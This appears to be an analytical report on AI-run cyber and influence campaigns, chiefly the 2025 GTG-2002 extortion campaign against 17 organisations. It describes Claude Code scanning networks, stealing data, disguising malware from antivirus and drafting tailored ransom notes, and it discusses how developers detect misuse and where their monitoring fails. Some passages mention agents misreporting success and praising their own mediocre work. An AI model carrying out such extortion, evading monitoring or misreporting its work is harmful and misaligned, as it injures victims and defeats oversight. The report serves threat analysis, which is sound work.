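# What AI-Run Cyber and Influence Campaigns Show About AI Support for Weapons Projects

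## What is sustained operational support, and why look for it in cyber and influence campaigns?

Sustained operational support is help that an AI system gives across many linked tasks over days, weeks or months, as opposed to an answer to a single question. It includes breaking a large job into steps, doing some of them, keeping track of what has happened, and changing the plan when something goes wrong.

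Sustained operational support matters for weapons projects because they take a long time. A weapons project here means an effort to design, make and test a physical weapon, whether conventional, chemical, biological or nuclear. There is little direct evidence on whether AI could help to run one, but there is more on its use in cyber and influence campaigns. Since 2024, AI developers have published threat intelligence reports, which describe misuse that they found on their own services and stopped. The operators in these reports (the people or groups directing the AI) used models for hacking, espionage, extortion and influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. One extortion campaign in 2025 targeted 17 organisations, and some of the campaigns lasted for months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the fullest accounts,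 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Whether such campaigns show that AI could help to plan and manage a long physical weapons project is a harder matter than it looks.

### One question and six weeks

Suppose a fraudster wants small firms to pay false invoices. He could ask a chatbot to write a convincing invoice. The chatbot would refuse or comply, and either way the exchange would be over in a minute. Or he could have an AI system run the whole scheme for six weeks. The system would draw up a list of firms, write to them, note who answered, send reminders, work out why one batch of letters got no replies, rewrite the letters and send him a summary every evening. Hardly any of these steps is worse than writing the invoice, but together they give him something close to an office staff.

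Anthropic's safety planning attributes most of the weapons risk from its models to sustained help. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that biosecurity specialists had persuaded the company that most of what a model could add to the risk was help with slow processes that need repeated interactions. The protections therefore do not aim to stop someone from learning a commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries spread over weeks if not months.

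One objection, which Anthropic itself raised, is that a person might quickly get a good plan from a model and then spend months carrying it out alone. The company had no confident view on how likely this was and provisionally left it out of its main analysis. Assuming that this case could be set aside was convenient, since Anthropic admitted that its protections were weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, though the assumption may still be right. The company also saw no solid real-world statistics from which to quantify the risk, so it couldn't check the assumption against experience. If short plans are enough, evidence about six-week campaigns matters less for weapons than it seems to.

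### How a model that forgets can carry a long operation

A session is one continuous run of work with a model. Everything the model takes into account during a session has to fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Each new session begins with an empty window, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its agentic coding tool (a program that writes and runs code and commands by itself to reach a goal). Without a way to carry information between sessions, a model supporting a six-week operation would start each day with no record of the earlier work.

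Three additions work around this. Tools let the model run commands, edit files or search the web, and the results go back into its context window, where they shape the next step. A model that works in this loop towards a goal is an agent. It can start other agents, called subagents, for particular jobs. Each subagent works in its own window and returns only a summary, which saves space in the main agent's window, and several can work at the same time.

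The third addition, the persistent memory file, does the most to help an AI continue work over weeks. It is a stored document of instructions and records that the AI reads at the start of each session. In Claude Code, the user writes one kind of file, and the model writes another based on the corrections it receives. These files guide the model, but it may not always follow them. Anthropic warns users that the model follows long files less reliably and may pick either instruction when two conflict.

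Misusers rely on the same ordinary features. Anthropic found that GTG-10007, its label for a Chinese-speaking espionage group that misused its models, saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. Some influence operators reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The engineering is also ordinary. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a working long-running agent takes an evening to build, and that most of what large companies add is security, monitoring and fault recovery.

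An engineer at Anthropic describes two persistent problems: models lose coherence on long tasks as their context window fills, and agents that grade their own work tend to praise it even when it is plainly mediocre. To address this, he divided the work among a planner, a builder and a checker, which passed files to one another. He gave this group and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes simple video games. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The group produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one engineer's comparison on one request, and the runs lasted hours rather than weeks. The limits are also changing, and he dropped some of the supporting structure when a newer model no longer needed it.

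### Six functions to look for

Comparing a hacking campaign with a missile workshop takes a description of the work that belongs to neither trade. The catalogue that security analysts normally use, MITRE ATT&CK, lists attackers' tactics and techniques, and it misses the part that matters here. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned into that catalogue and gave each account a risk score. One espionage actor reached the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, a number comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk actors. What set it apart was orchestration: splitting a campaign into tasks, assigning them to AI agents or tools, and combining the results. The catalogue had no entry for that. (The score is Anthropic's own, and it counts how much the model contributed to the harm, so a campaign that handed most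 of its work to AI was always likely to rank high.)

A checklist of six functions serves better. It is a working list made for this comparison, not a published standard.

1. Planning and splitting up work. This means turning a goal into tasks, putting them in order and deciding who or what does each one.
2. Keeping records between sessions. The test is whether a fresh session, or a new person, could pick up the work from the notes.
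3. Carrying out tasks, such as writing code, running commands or drafting documents. Most of what people picture when they hear of an "AI-run" attack belongs here.
4. Coordinating people or parallel workstreams. In some influence operations shared instruction files did this so thoroughly that the people producing content never needed to know one another.
5. Finding out why something failed and revising. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security software had caught its tools, and rebuild them if it had.
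6. Administration, purchasing and reporting. A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic had Claude write staff contracts and the criteria for scoring employees' articles, and then recommend whom to keep and whom to fire.

If the AI carries out many tasks in a case but does no planning, the case is weak evidence about management, however much damage the operator did.

Three more features of any case matter. One is how long it lasted, though a campaign's length can overstate how long AI agents kept working. Anthropic describes groups of agents attacking several victims with little supervision "for hours or days at a time". Campaigns lasted much longer, so much of their continuity presumably came from stored files, scheduled jobs and people returning to start the next piece of work.

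Another consideration is which decisions stayed with humans. In the 2026 cyber cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the findings and reviewing results. The company also treats autonomy and harm as separate scales, because a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

The last question is whether the operator could have done it without AI. Uplift is the usual term for how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and judges that a lone activist, a criminal crew and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. That may well be right, but it is an investigator's estimate, because nobody observed the same people attempting the same campaigns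 without AI. The term also covers both an expert who saves time and a beginner who can now do something he couldn't do before, and for weapons the difference between these gains is large.

### Why assessors turn to digital misuse

Direct evidence from weapons projects would be better, but little is available. Long weapons projects seem to be rare, though nobody has a good count, and they are secret. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually been the ones to uncover weapons work, by piecing it together from recovered hardware and public sources. Even insiders may not know they are working on weapons. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

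Testing cannot easily fill the gap, because no one can ask volunteers to spend six months building a real weapon with and without AI. Researchers instead test parts of the work or substitute tasks, and for a long time they mostly tested models' answers to questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier biology benchmarks put a single query to a model, and that earlier studies of uplift were short and had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Even a good test measures only what a model can do, not whether anyone would use it to make a weapon.

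These drawbacks are less severe for digital misuse. It is common enough that the 832 accounts Guru and colleagues studied were only a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned in a single year. It happens on the developer's own service, where the developer can follow the requests over time. It also involves real operators, who have their own aims and meet actual obstacles.

Influence campaigns involve running an organisation, which hacking mostly does not. Operators had Claude produce doctrine manuals, databases of targets, employment contracts and schemes for ranking staff, work that in Anthropic's words would otherwise need "a staffed program office". A weapons project needs such an office too, so in that one respect a propaganda outlet may be a closer comparison than a hacking operation.

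Still, being able to study digital campaigns does not make them good models of physical projects. In September 2026 Anthropic also published cases of people using its models in actual weapons work. These cases bear on the question more directly, but there are only a few.

### The argument in premises

The inference that many readers draw from these campaigns goes like this:

- Premise 1: AI has managed digital operations with many stages.
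- Premise 2: Weapons projects also need management.
- Conclusion: Therefore AI could manage a weapons project.

This conclusion follows only if managing a cyber or influence campaign is similar enough to managing a weapons project for success to carry over. Someone who runs a daily newspaper well may or may not be able to run a shipyard, depending on what the two jobs have in common.

The word "managed" is a weak point in Premise 1. If people chose the targets and judged the results while the AI did the work in between, the AI carried out a large part of the operation but managed a smaller part. The six functions are meant to distinguish managing an operation from carrying it out.

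Premise 2 is true but gives the argument only limited support, because a weapons project needs more than management. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that, for attacks in general, help with planning does not remove the need to acquire materials, build the weapon and deploy it undetected. It also reports that evidence that AI improves the outcome of violent attacks is still limited. But according to the paper, agentic systems are getting better at connecting planning with physical and digital execution, and could cut some timelines from weeks to hours. If so, the gap between a good plan and a finished weapon may narrow.

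It would be easier to defend the more modest conclusion that AI could take over some of the six functions for people who already have the materials, the workshop and the skill. The digital cases would not have to show as much to support it, and it would still be worrying. But both conclusions depend on premise 1, and the evidence for premise 1 comes largely from what AI developers have chosen to publish about misuse of their own products.

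## How do developers detect these campaigns, and what can their reports not show?

In most published cases, detection begins inside the developer's own service. Requests to a model pass through the company's computers, where classifiers (programs that score text for signs of misuse) can flag them. One flag is seldom enough to establish misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could come from a criminal or from anyone else, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website. The company therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour rather than judging single exchanges.

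Developers also get leads from outside sources. Security firms publish what they find on victims' networks, and developers can compare it with their own records. In one of OpenAI's cases, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening malware. In another, OpenAI used a report by Anthropic to link an influence operation to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

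Investigators then read through the accounts and look for related ones, and they can uncover much more than the activity that prompted the search. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community, supposedly based in Israel, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work.

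Once its investigators are satisfied, the company bans the accounts. It usually passes indicators (technical traces such as server addresses) to other companies, sometimes informs the authorities, and adjusts its classifiers. Publishing a report is the last step and is voluntary. Anthropic published its September 2026 report on the 10th, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), about nine months after the company stopped the earliest activity the report describes.

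Google has a wider view than the other two because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google's researchers recently found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed test server, not through a user's account. The program uses several AI models to study software fixes and then attack websites that haven't installed them.

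### The series so far

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024, the same month Microsoft published a post on attackers' use of AI. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks. Since mid-2026 it has also published shorter reports on single subjects, such as *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, with a statistical study in between.

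Google Threat Intelligence Group published its first study in January 2025 and an update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), that November. Further issues followed in February, May, September and November 2026. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google made its strongest claim of the series in the November 2026 issue, that exploit_agent was its first case of attackers fully automating both the search for weaknesses and their exploitation. Two months earlier, Google had found only partly automated efforts.

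### What 832 banned accounts can show

Nearly everything in these series is a case study. The main exception is Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, which covers March 2025 to March 2026 and allows some counting.

The researchers selected accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the operator's techniques. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. The analysis could not include anything the summaries left out.

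Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) had used Claude to develop malware, the most common use. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network. The 67.3% is a share of banned accounts with good evidence against them, so it does not show what proportion of hackers use AI to write malware, or what proportion of Claude's users are hackers.

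Each account's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the sum of three parts: the threat the actor poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Anthropic wanted to catch people early, and multiplying the parts, as a more traditional formula would, would give a score of zero to an actor with working malware and no known victim. As a result, Guru and colleagues acknowledge, the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

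The study concludes from these scores that orchestration now distinguishes dangerous actors from the rest better than technical skill does. If that is right, it matters well beyond hacking, because it suggests that an unskilled group with well-organised AI agents could be more dangerous than a skilled group without them. However, the data support only one of the conclusion's two parts.

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between an actor's skill and the rest of its score, after removing skill from the score so as not to compare it with itself. The number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that each factor could account on its own for only 7% to 8% of the variation.

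No such figure exists for orchestration, because the catalogue has no entry for it and nobody coded the 832 accounts for it separately. The evidence is essentially the one espionage actor with the maximum score, GTG-1002. One case, however striking, can't establish what separates high-risk from low-risk actors among 832, especially when handing work to AI itself raises the score.

The data do point to hands-on work inside a network. The 54 actors who used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was as strong a marker. This is partly a result of the scoring, which weights such activities heavily. It is also hard to reconcile with the headline. Guru and colleagues write that the actors who gained most from AI did not necessarily use Claude across several stages of an attack, and chaining stages together is most of what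 they mean by orchestration.

The way accounts entered the sample may also partly explain the low correlation between skill and harm. If Anthropic notices an account only when the operator is visibly skilled or the harm is serious, clumsy operators who do little harm never enter the data. Leaving them out makes skill and harm look less closely related than they are among attackers in general. The published figures are not enough to estimate the size of this effect.

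The claim about orchestration would be fairly simple to test. Reviewers who did not know the scores could record whether each account shows orchestration, and the researchers could then check whether orchestration predicts something outside the score, such as confirmed victims. Until somebody does that, the claim is a plausible hypothesis from experienced investigators.

The study also found that the share of actors with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also see more operators asking for help inside live networks, which better detection would not obviously produce, so some of the rise is probably real.

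### What a reader cannot see

The reports cover only operators who were caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. A French-speaking data thief in Anthropic's September report had left one of his server addresses and several access keys exposed. More careful operators can divide their work among providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different models at different points in an operation. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an extreme case, reported by the security firm Acronis, in which one operator connected more than 10 AI models to hacking tools and assigned them tasks through messaging apps. No single developer would have seen that whole operation. When a model runs on the attacker's own hardware, as some of those behind exploit_agent can, there may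 be no developer monitoring it.

This makes misuse look rarer, and misusers clumsier, than they probably are. It may also hide planning in particular, if an operator plans with one model and carries out the work with another. For weapons the gap could be wide, since a government programme has good reason to stay away from a foreign company's servers. (The group in Yemen that used Claude for missile work shows that not everyone does.)

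Developers may also lose sight of some activity they can now see. In November 2026 Anthropic began a public test of a misuse monitoring system for business customers. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the system looks for misuse spread over many requests, but Anthropic cannot read the conversations. The customer's own security team reviews them and reports back. This is good for privacy, but what Anthropic learns about a case will depend partly on what the customer passes on.

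Selection for publication biases the reports in the opposite direction. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical. Only 54 of the 832 accounts in the earlier study had used Claude for lateral movement, but someone who read only the case studies might think the typical misuser sends teams of agents through live networks. The case studies can still show that AI *can* support a long operation, because one well-documented case would be enough, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often this happens.

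Developers also see what people type and what the model produces, but much less of what happens afterwards. OpenAI wrote that it could not verify any off-platform activity by one Russian-speaking malware developer. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam in Indonesia whose operators claimed to take in thousands of dollars a day, a claim OpenAI could not confirm. Criminals and propagandists have reasons to exaggerate, including impressing their bosses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, an Iranian influence operation's internal reports appeared to inflate its results through misleading calculations. If a developer repeats such claims and readers forget where they came from, the campaigns look more successful than they were.

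AI developers can miss harm for the same reason. The malware developer mostly obtained pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere, so OpenAI's records do not show any damage that followed. Agentic coding tools let AI developers see more of what happens, because the results of each command return to the model. But a model's reports of success can be wrong, which is one reason for the dispute over the 2025 espionage report.

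The gap is much wider with physical work. *Houthis used Claude to develop missiles, test-fired rocket* (Raj, 2026) reports that engineers in Yemen returned to Claude within hours of a failed rocket test to find out what had gone wrong, which is how Anthropic knew about the test. If the rocket had flown well, they might have had nothing to ask. Developers may therefore hear more about failures than successes in weapons work, the opposite of what happens with fraudsters who boast.

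Uplift is the hardest thing to judge from these records, and neither Anthropic's high estimates nor OpenAI's low ones have a comparison group. OpenAI concludes that its models gave attackers nothing new if they could have got the same help from public sources. This standard will tend to understate what a beginner gains, because a beginner may not know how to use what is publicly available. Anthropic compares a campaign with the number of skilled people it would once have needed, which overstates uplift if the operator already had the skill or would have bought ready-made tools.

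Outsiders can't correct for much of this, because developers mostly withhold the transcripts. They have decent reasons, since a full record could expose victims or help future attackers. But without the transcripts, readers are left with any slant in the company's own summary, whether it overstates or understates the danger. They also can't check whether an AI "orchestrated" an intrusion or followed a script written by a person.

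The companies have much to gain from the slant. Google announced a new AI security product together with its November 2026 report, as Khaama Press notes, and Anthropic used a case from its September report to explain why businesses need its new monitoring system. OpenAI opened its October 2025 report by recalling its submission to the White House on AI policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* partly concerns accounts that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity prices, and its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* concerns attempts to copy its models. The facts in both may be sound, but OpenAI's business depends on data centres, so it is not a neutral judge of campaigns against them.

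Developers have commercial reasons both to emphasise misuse and to play it down. A frightening report helps to sell defences and supports a case for regulation, but it also publicises that the company's own product helped criminals. In October 2025 OpenAI emphasised that its models had refused openly malicious requests and that people used ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as to run them. Both points make the product look good, but the second is the company's own estimate, and the first is less reassuring because the same models supplied building blocks for malware.

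### What the developers can say in reply

Outsiders can check some of what developers report. Developers share indicators with companies that observe the attackers independently, and the accounts sometimes match. In July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on the attacks through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic later attributed to a Russian espionage group. OpenAI's cases overlap with published research from the security firms Trellix, Proofpoint and Volexity.

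This evidence mostly corroborates the break-ins and who was behind them, rather than what the AI contributed. OpenAI found an overlap between the Korean-language accounts and a campaign that Trellix had described, but no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign. The link was closer for the Chinese-language accounts, since some of the code that the operators had worked on with ChatGPT resembled malware that Volexity and Proofpoint had already tracked.

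The strongest outside evidence on AI's role comes from investigators who get hold of the attackers' own setup. The server that held exploit_agent also held data stolen from victims, and a Russian-language comment in its configuration file showed where to put the access keys for the AI models. Acronis documented the tools and reusable instructions of the operator with 10 models. Neither finding depended on an AI developer's reading of its own logs, and both support the general claim that attackers now delegate linked stages of an operation to AI agents.

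The developers also point to their caution. Anthropic calls groups "suspected" state actors and describes its attribution of the hotel attacks as consistent with public reporting. OpenAI declined to attribute the Korean-language accounts to North Korea, though the signs suggested it was responsible. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic wrote that it had no evidence of a working weapon in the field, a narrower claim than saying there was none. Such wording is useful, but in the cyber cases it is mostly about who the attackers were, and Anthropic is often much bolder about what AI added.

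### Old playbooks and new orchestrators

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not gain novel offensive capability from its models. A report eleven months later seems to conflict with this. In its cyber section, titled "From assistant to orchestrator," Anthropic argued that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

Timing explains some of the difference, since models and the tools around them improved a good deal in those months. It cannot explain all of it, because Anthropic published its espionage case in November 2025, only a month after OpenAI's judgement. The companies were also watching different products, so they were likely to see different things. The Russian-speaking malware developer in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT for code and took it elsewhere, and OpenAI's models ran none of his tools. In the study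 by Guru and colleagues, 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code, which can run commands itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic also define a gain from AI differently. OpenAI asks whether AI gave attackers a capability that they could not have found elsewhere, while Anthropic asks how much faster, wider and deeper an operation became. Their accounts can therefore seem to disagree even when both are accurate. For example, a burglar who used to need four accomplices might now work alone. OpenAI could accurately say that he picks the same locks in the same way, and Anthropic could accurately say that he poses a new problem for the police.

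Most of the later evidence fits that reading. All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study matched techniques already in the catalogue. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in November 2026 that attackers mostly target known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a much larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. OpenAI has not changed its position either. It said the methods in its October 2026 cases largely resembled those used before generative AI, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. Emphasis can shift even within one company. Google's analysts said in November 2025 that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains, but in February 2026 they were describing such gains again.

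It remains unclear whether AI has let particular people do things they could not do before. OpenAI concluded that a Chinese-language phishing group had mainly gained "incremental efficiency". Anthropic believes that single operators have run campaigns that until recently required teams, and *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) attributes a similar view to Google. These judgements concern different attackers, and nobody has tested them. Anthropic's seems more likely to be right about the best-organised cases of 2026, and OpenAI's about ordinary misuse in 2025.

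The old-playbook view is less reassuring for weapons than it sounds. An armed group that wants a missile needs people who can carry out known steps in the right order over a long time, not a new kind of missile. AI that only adds labour could still replace some of those people.

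## What did AI do in the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations?

By August 2025, Anthropic was already arguing that one person with an AI agent could do the work of a criminal team, and its main example was an extortion campaign. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how a criminal the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations in roughly a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The demands ranged from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. Security researchers call this "vibe hacking", in which the user states a goal in ordinary language and leaves the technical steps to the agent.

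The number of victims and the dates of the campaign are both uncertain. Anthropic writes in its full report that the campaign "potentially" affected 17 organisations, and in a shorter public summary that the operator "targeted" them, so neither document gives the number of successful break-ins. The Hacker News (2025) dates the operation to July 2025, while Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on a later case, dates the company's findings to June. Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* puts the campaign's length at more than three months. The operator may have been active for three months, with the count of 17 covering only the last month, but none of these accounts confirms this.

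### A standing set of orders

The operator gave Claude Code a persistent memory file containing their preferred methods, a scheme for ranking targets and a cover story that made the work look legitimate. Anthropic has published only a simulated version of this file, so its details are illustrative. It includes a seven-step checklist for each new network and reminders to keep logs and create few files.

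The file worked like an operations manual. It gave Claude instructions at the start of every session, whereas a gang has to train each new member. According to Anthropic, this let Claude repeat the same pattern of attack on very different organisations while adjusting to each one's defences.

The manual left much for Claude to decide. Alex Moix, an Anthropic investigator, said in a company video (transcript on Hugging Face) that the operator told Claude to use whatever it knew and to keep trying until it succeeded. According to Anthropic's report, Claude decided how to get into each network, which data to take, how much ransom to ask for, and how to word a demand to frighten a particular victim. The company describes these decisions as both tactical and strategic.

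"Strategic" overstates some of these decisions. Judging how much a victim can pay is a real business decision, and Claude seems to have made it, or at least proposed an answer. But the operator had apparently made the larger decisions in advance: what crime to commit, what kind of organisation to target, and whether to encrypt files, as ransomware gangs do, or threaten to publish them. In its public summary, Anthropic writes that the operator "allowed" Claude to make its decisions, which suggests the operator could overrule them at any time.

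### From the first scan to the ransom note

Claude Code automated much of the search for targets. It scanned thousands of VPN systems, which employees use to log in from outside, and sorted the results by country and technology. The operator set the criteria, which Anthropic's investigators described in the video as a particular type of VPN and passwords that were already known or looked easy to guess. They said the operator did not care what sector an organisation was in, so the targets included both a church and a defence contractor. Anthropic reports "high success rates" for the scans but gives no rate, and it does not say who narrowed thousands of systems down to 17 organisations. One of its simulated logs includes several abandoned targets but no reasons for abandoning them.

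Claude's role in breaking into the networks is less clear. During live intrusions, it scanned the victims' networks, identified the most important servers and collected login details. It also wrote malicious software and disguised it to evade antivirus programs. Anthropic describes Claude's role at this stage as both "direct operational support" and "providing guidance", so it is unclear whether the operator typed some of the commands. Claude may not have gained the initial access either. Anthropic notes in its November report that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, but neither report explains how the operator obtained access to them.

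The operator appears to have left most of the theft to Claude. Moix said that at the church, Claude looked for the computers of people likely to hold sensitive files, such as administrators and finance staff, and collected what it found while the operator only nudged it. The data stolen across the campaign included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and defence documents under US export controls. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 17 organisations had data stolen, only that "multiple" did.

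Claude may have saved the operator the most time by sorting the stolen files, which is slow, dull work for a person. After Claude had finished collecting the files, the operator asked it to sort them, and it pulled out thousands of individual records and arranged them so that the operator could make money from them. In the church's files it found information on donors, and it suggested that threatening to reveal who they were and how much they gave might be enough to make the church pay. Nobody has said whether the operator checked such conclusions against the files.

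Claude then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote "profit plans" listing several ways to make money from the same data: blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or extort the individuals whose details were in it. The simulated plan includes an estimate of the chance of success and ends with a recommendation. It is written as advice, so somebody presumably chose among the options, but Anthropic does not say who, or how often the operator changed the amount demanded.

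Anthropic documents the ransom notes in the most detail. Claude tailored them to each victim, with exact financial figures, the number of employees and threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes appeared when the victim's machines started up, and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours with penalties that grew with delay. Anthropic describes no negotiations, no payments and no case in which the operator carried out a threat. Gizmodo calls the scheme the most profitable AI cybercrime to date, but says it is unclear how much money the hacker got or how many firms paid.

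### Scoring the case

Measured against the six functions of sustained operational support, the campaign scores well on doing the work and poorly on coordinating it.

| Function | Evidence in this case | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and splitting up work | The operator's file laid out the methods. Claude planned within each intrusion and drew up each extortion scheme. | Good, but shared with the operator |
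| Keeping records between sessions | The file carried the methods from one session to the next, and Claude kept track of stolen logins. | Good |
| Carrying out tasks | Claude did some of the work at every stage. | Strong |
| Coordinating people or parallel workstreams | Anthropic identifies only one person and offers little on parallel work. | Almost none |
| Finding out why something failed and revising | Claude offered new disguises for software when the first ones failed. | Real but narrow |
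| Administration, purchasing and reporting | Claude wrote summaries and set prices. Anthropic mentions no purchasing. | Partial |

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much of the planning Claude did. Jacob Klein, who heads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. In November Anthropic wrote of the same case that humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both can be true, since a person can give constant directions without typing any commands. But the emphasis suited the story each time. In August this campaign was the news, and by November it was the older case that made a new one look like an escalation. Anthropic has not published two figures that would help, the number of instructions the operator gave and how long Claude worked between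 them. The cautious reading is that a person directed the campaign and Claude carried it out, planning a good deal of the work on each victim.

Almost all the evidence that Claude corrected errors comes from its work on disguising software. When its first attempts to hide a program from antivirus software failed, it proposed other methods and added fallbacks. This was real revision, but it was easy because the antivirus software either blocks the program or doesn't, the result is known quickly, and trying again takes little effort. Anthropic doesn't say who noticed the failures. The operator may have reported each one to Claude, in which case a person did part of the diagnosis. One of the simulated logs includes a request to repair broken tools, which also suggests that the operator reported failures. Anthropic gives no example of a slower and less obvious failure, such as a victim who ignores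 the ransom note and an attacker who has to work out why.

The criminal apparently worked alone, so there were no people for AI to coordinate. It is also doubtful that Claude worked on several victims in parallel. Anthropic's report refers to extracting information from several organisations "simultaneously", but in the video its investigators describe Claude finishing with one victim, with some steering, before moving on to the next. They do not mention one agent handing work to others, as happened in later cases. So if AI allowed the criminal to work without partners, it removed the need for coordination rather than providing it. A project that needs several people would still need someone, or something, to coordinate them.

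### Did one person replace a team?

OODA Loop quotes Klein as saying that a single person can now do what would otherwise have taken "maybe a team of sophisticated actors". Anthropic makes this claim more strongly in some places than in others. Early in the full report, it writes only that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for individuals to carry out by hand, which implies that one person could have done it slowly. In the report's conclusions, it credits a single operator with the impact of an entire criminal team, and The Japan Times repeated that version. The public summary makes the strongest claim, that the attacks would otherwise have required a team.

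The best test of the strong version would be a comparison with the same operator's record before AI, including how many organisations they attacked per month and how many partners they had. Failing that, researchers could compare GTG-2002 with similar extortionists who worked without AI in the same year. They could also give professional security testers a set of practice networks, let half the testers use an AI agent, and compare the hours each group took. Anthropic provides none of these comparisons. The same report covers a Chinese actor who used Claude mostly as an assistant during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets, but that was probably espionage, and Anthropic does not say how many people took part.

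How many people the campaign would have needed without AI depends on missing information, such as how long each attack takes by hand. If a skilled intruder needs one day for each organisation, all 17 take 17 working days, and one person can attack them in a month. If each takes a working week, the total is 85 working days, or about four people for a month. But if the campaign lasted the three months that Gizmodo reports, those 85 days are little more than one person's work. One day and one week are guesses, and Anthropic's figures are compatible with either.

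A lone extortionist could also have bought some of the tools that a team might otherwise build. Anthropic's report describes a seller in Britain who offered ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200. The seller had used Claude to develop the kits, but customers did not need an AI agent of their own.

Even the number of people involved is an inference. Gizmodo reported Klein as saying that the campaign "appeared" to come from an individual hacker outside the United States, whereas OODA Loop's summary refers to a "cybercrime ring". Anthropic banned more than one account and does not explain how it ruled out a group that shared them. A partner who bought access, bargained with victims or moved the money without using Claude would probably not appear in Anthropic's records.

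Klein may still be right that the agent spared this criminal several partners, but Anthropic's report does not demonstrate it. The campaign combined network intrusion, programming, financial analysis and persuasive writing, and few people are good at all four. The agent's speed also supports his view. In the transcript on Hugging Face, Anthropic's investigators say that Claude Code could break in, find the data and copy it before a human defender would have had time to review an alert. Klein's team has also read the operator's sessions, which its critics have not.

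Klein's sentence also begins with a condition, "If you're a sophisticated actor". He was describing an expert who can do more alone, while the report's executive summary also stresses people with few technical skills. Anthropic does not say which of these GTG-2002 was, although it assesses the skill of others in the same report. It judged that the British ransomware seller could not implement encryption without Claude, and that a Russian-speaking malware developer knew the inner workings of Windows well but relied on Claude to write the code. The evidence of GTG-2002's skill is the word "sophisticated" and the instruction file, which seems to come from someone experienced, although the operator could have copied it or had an AI draft it.

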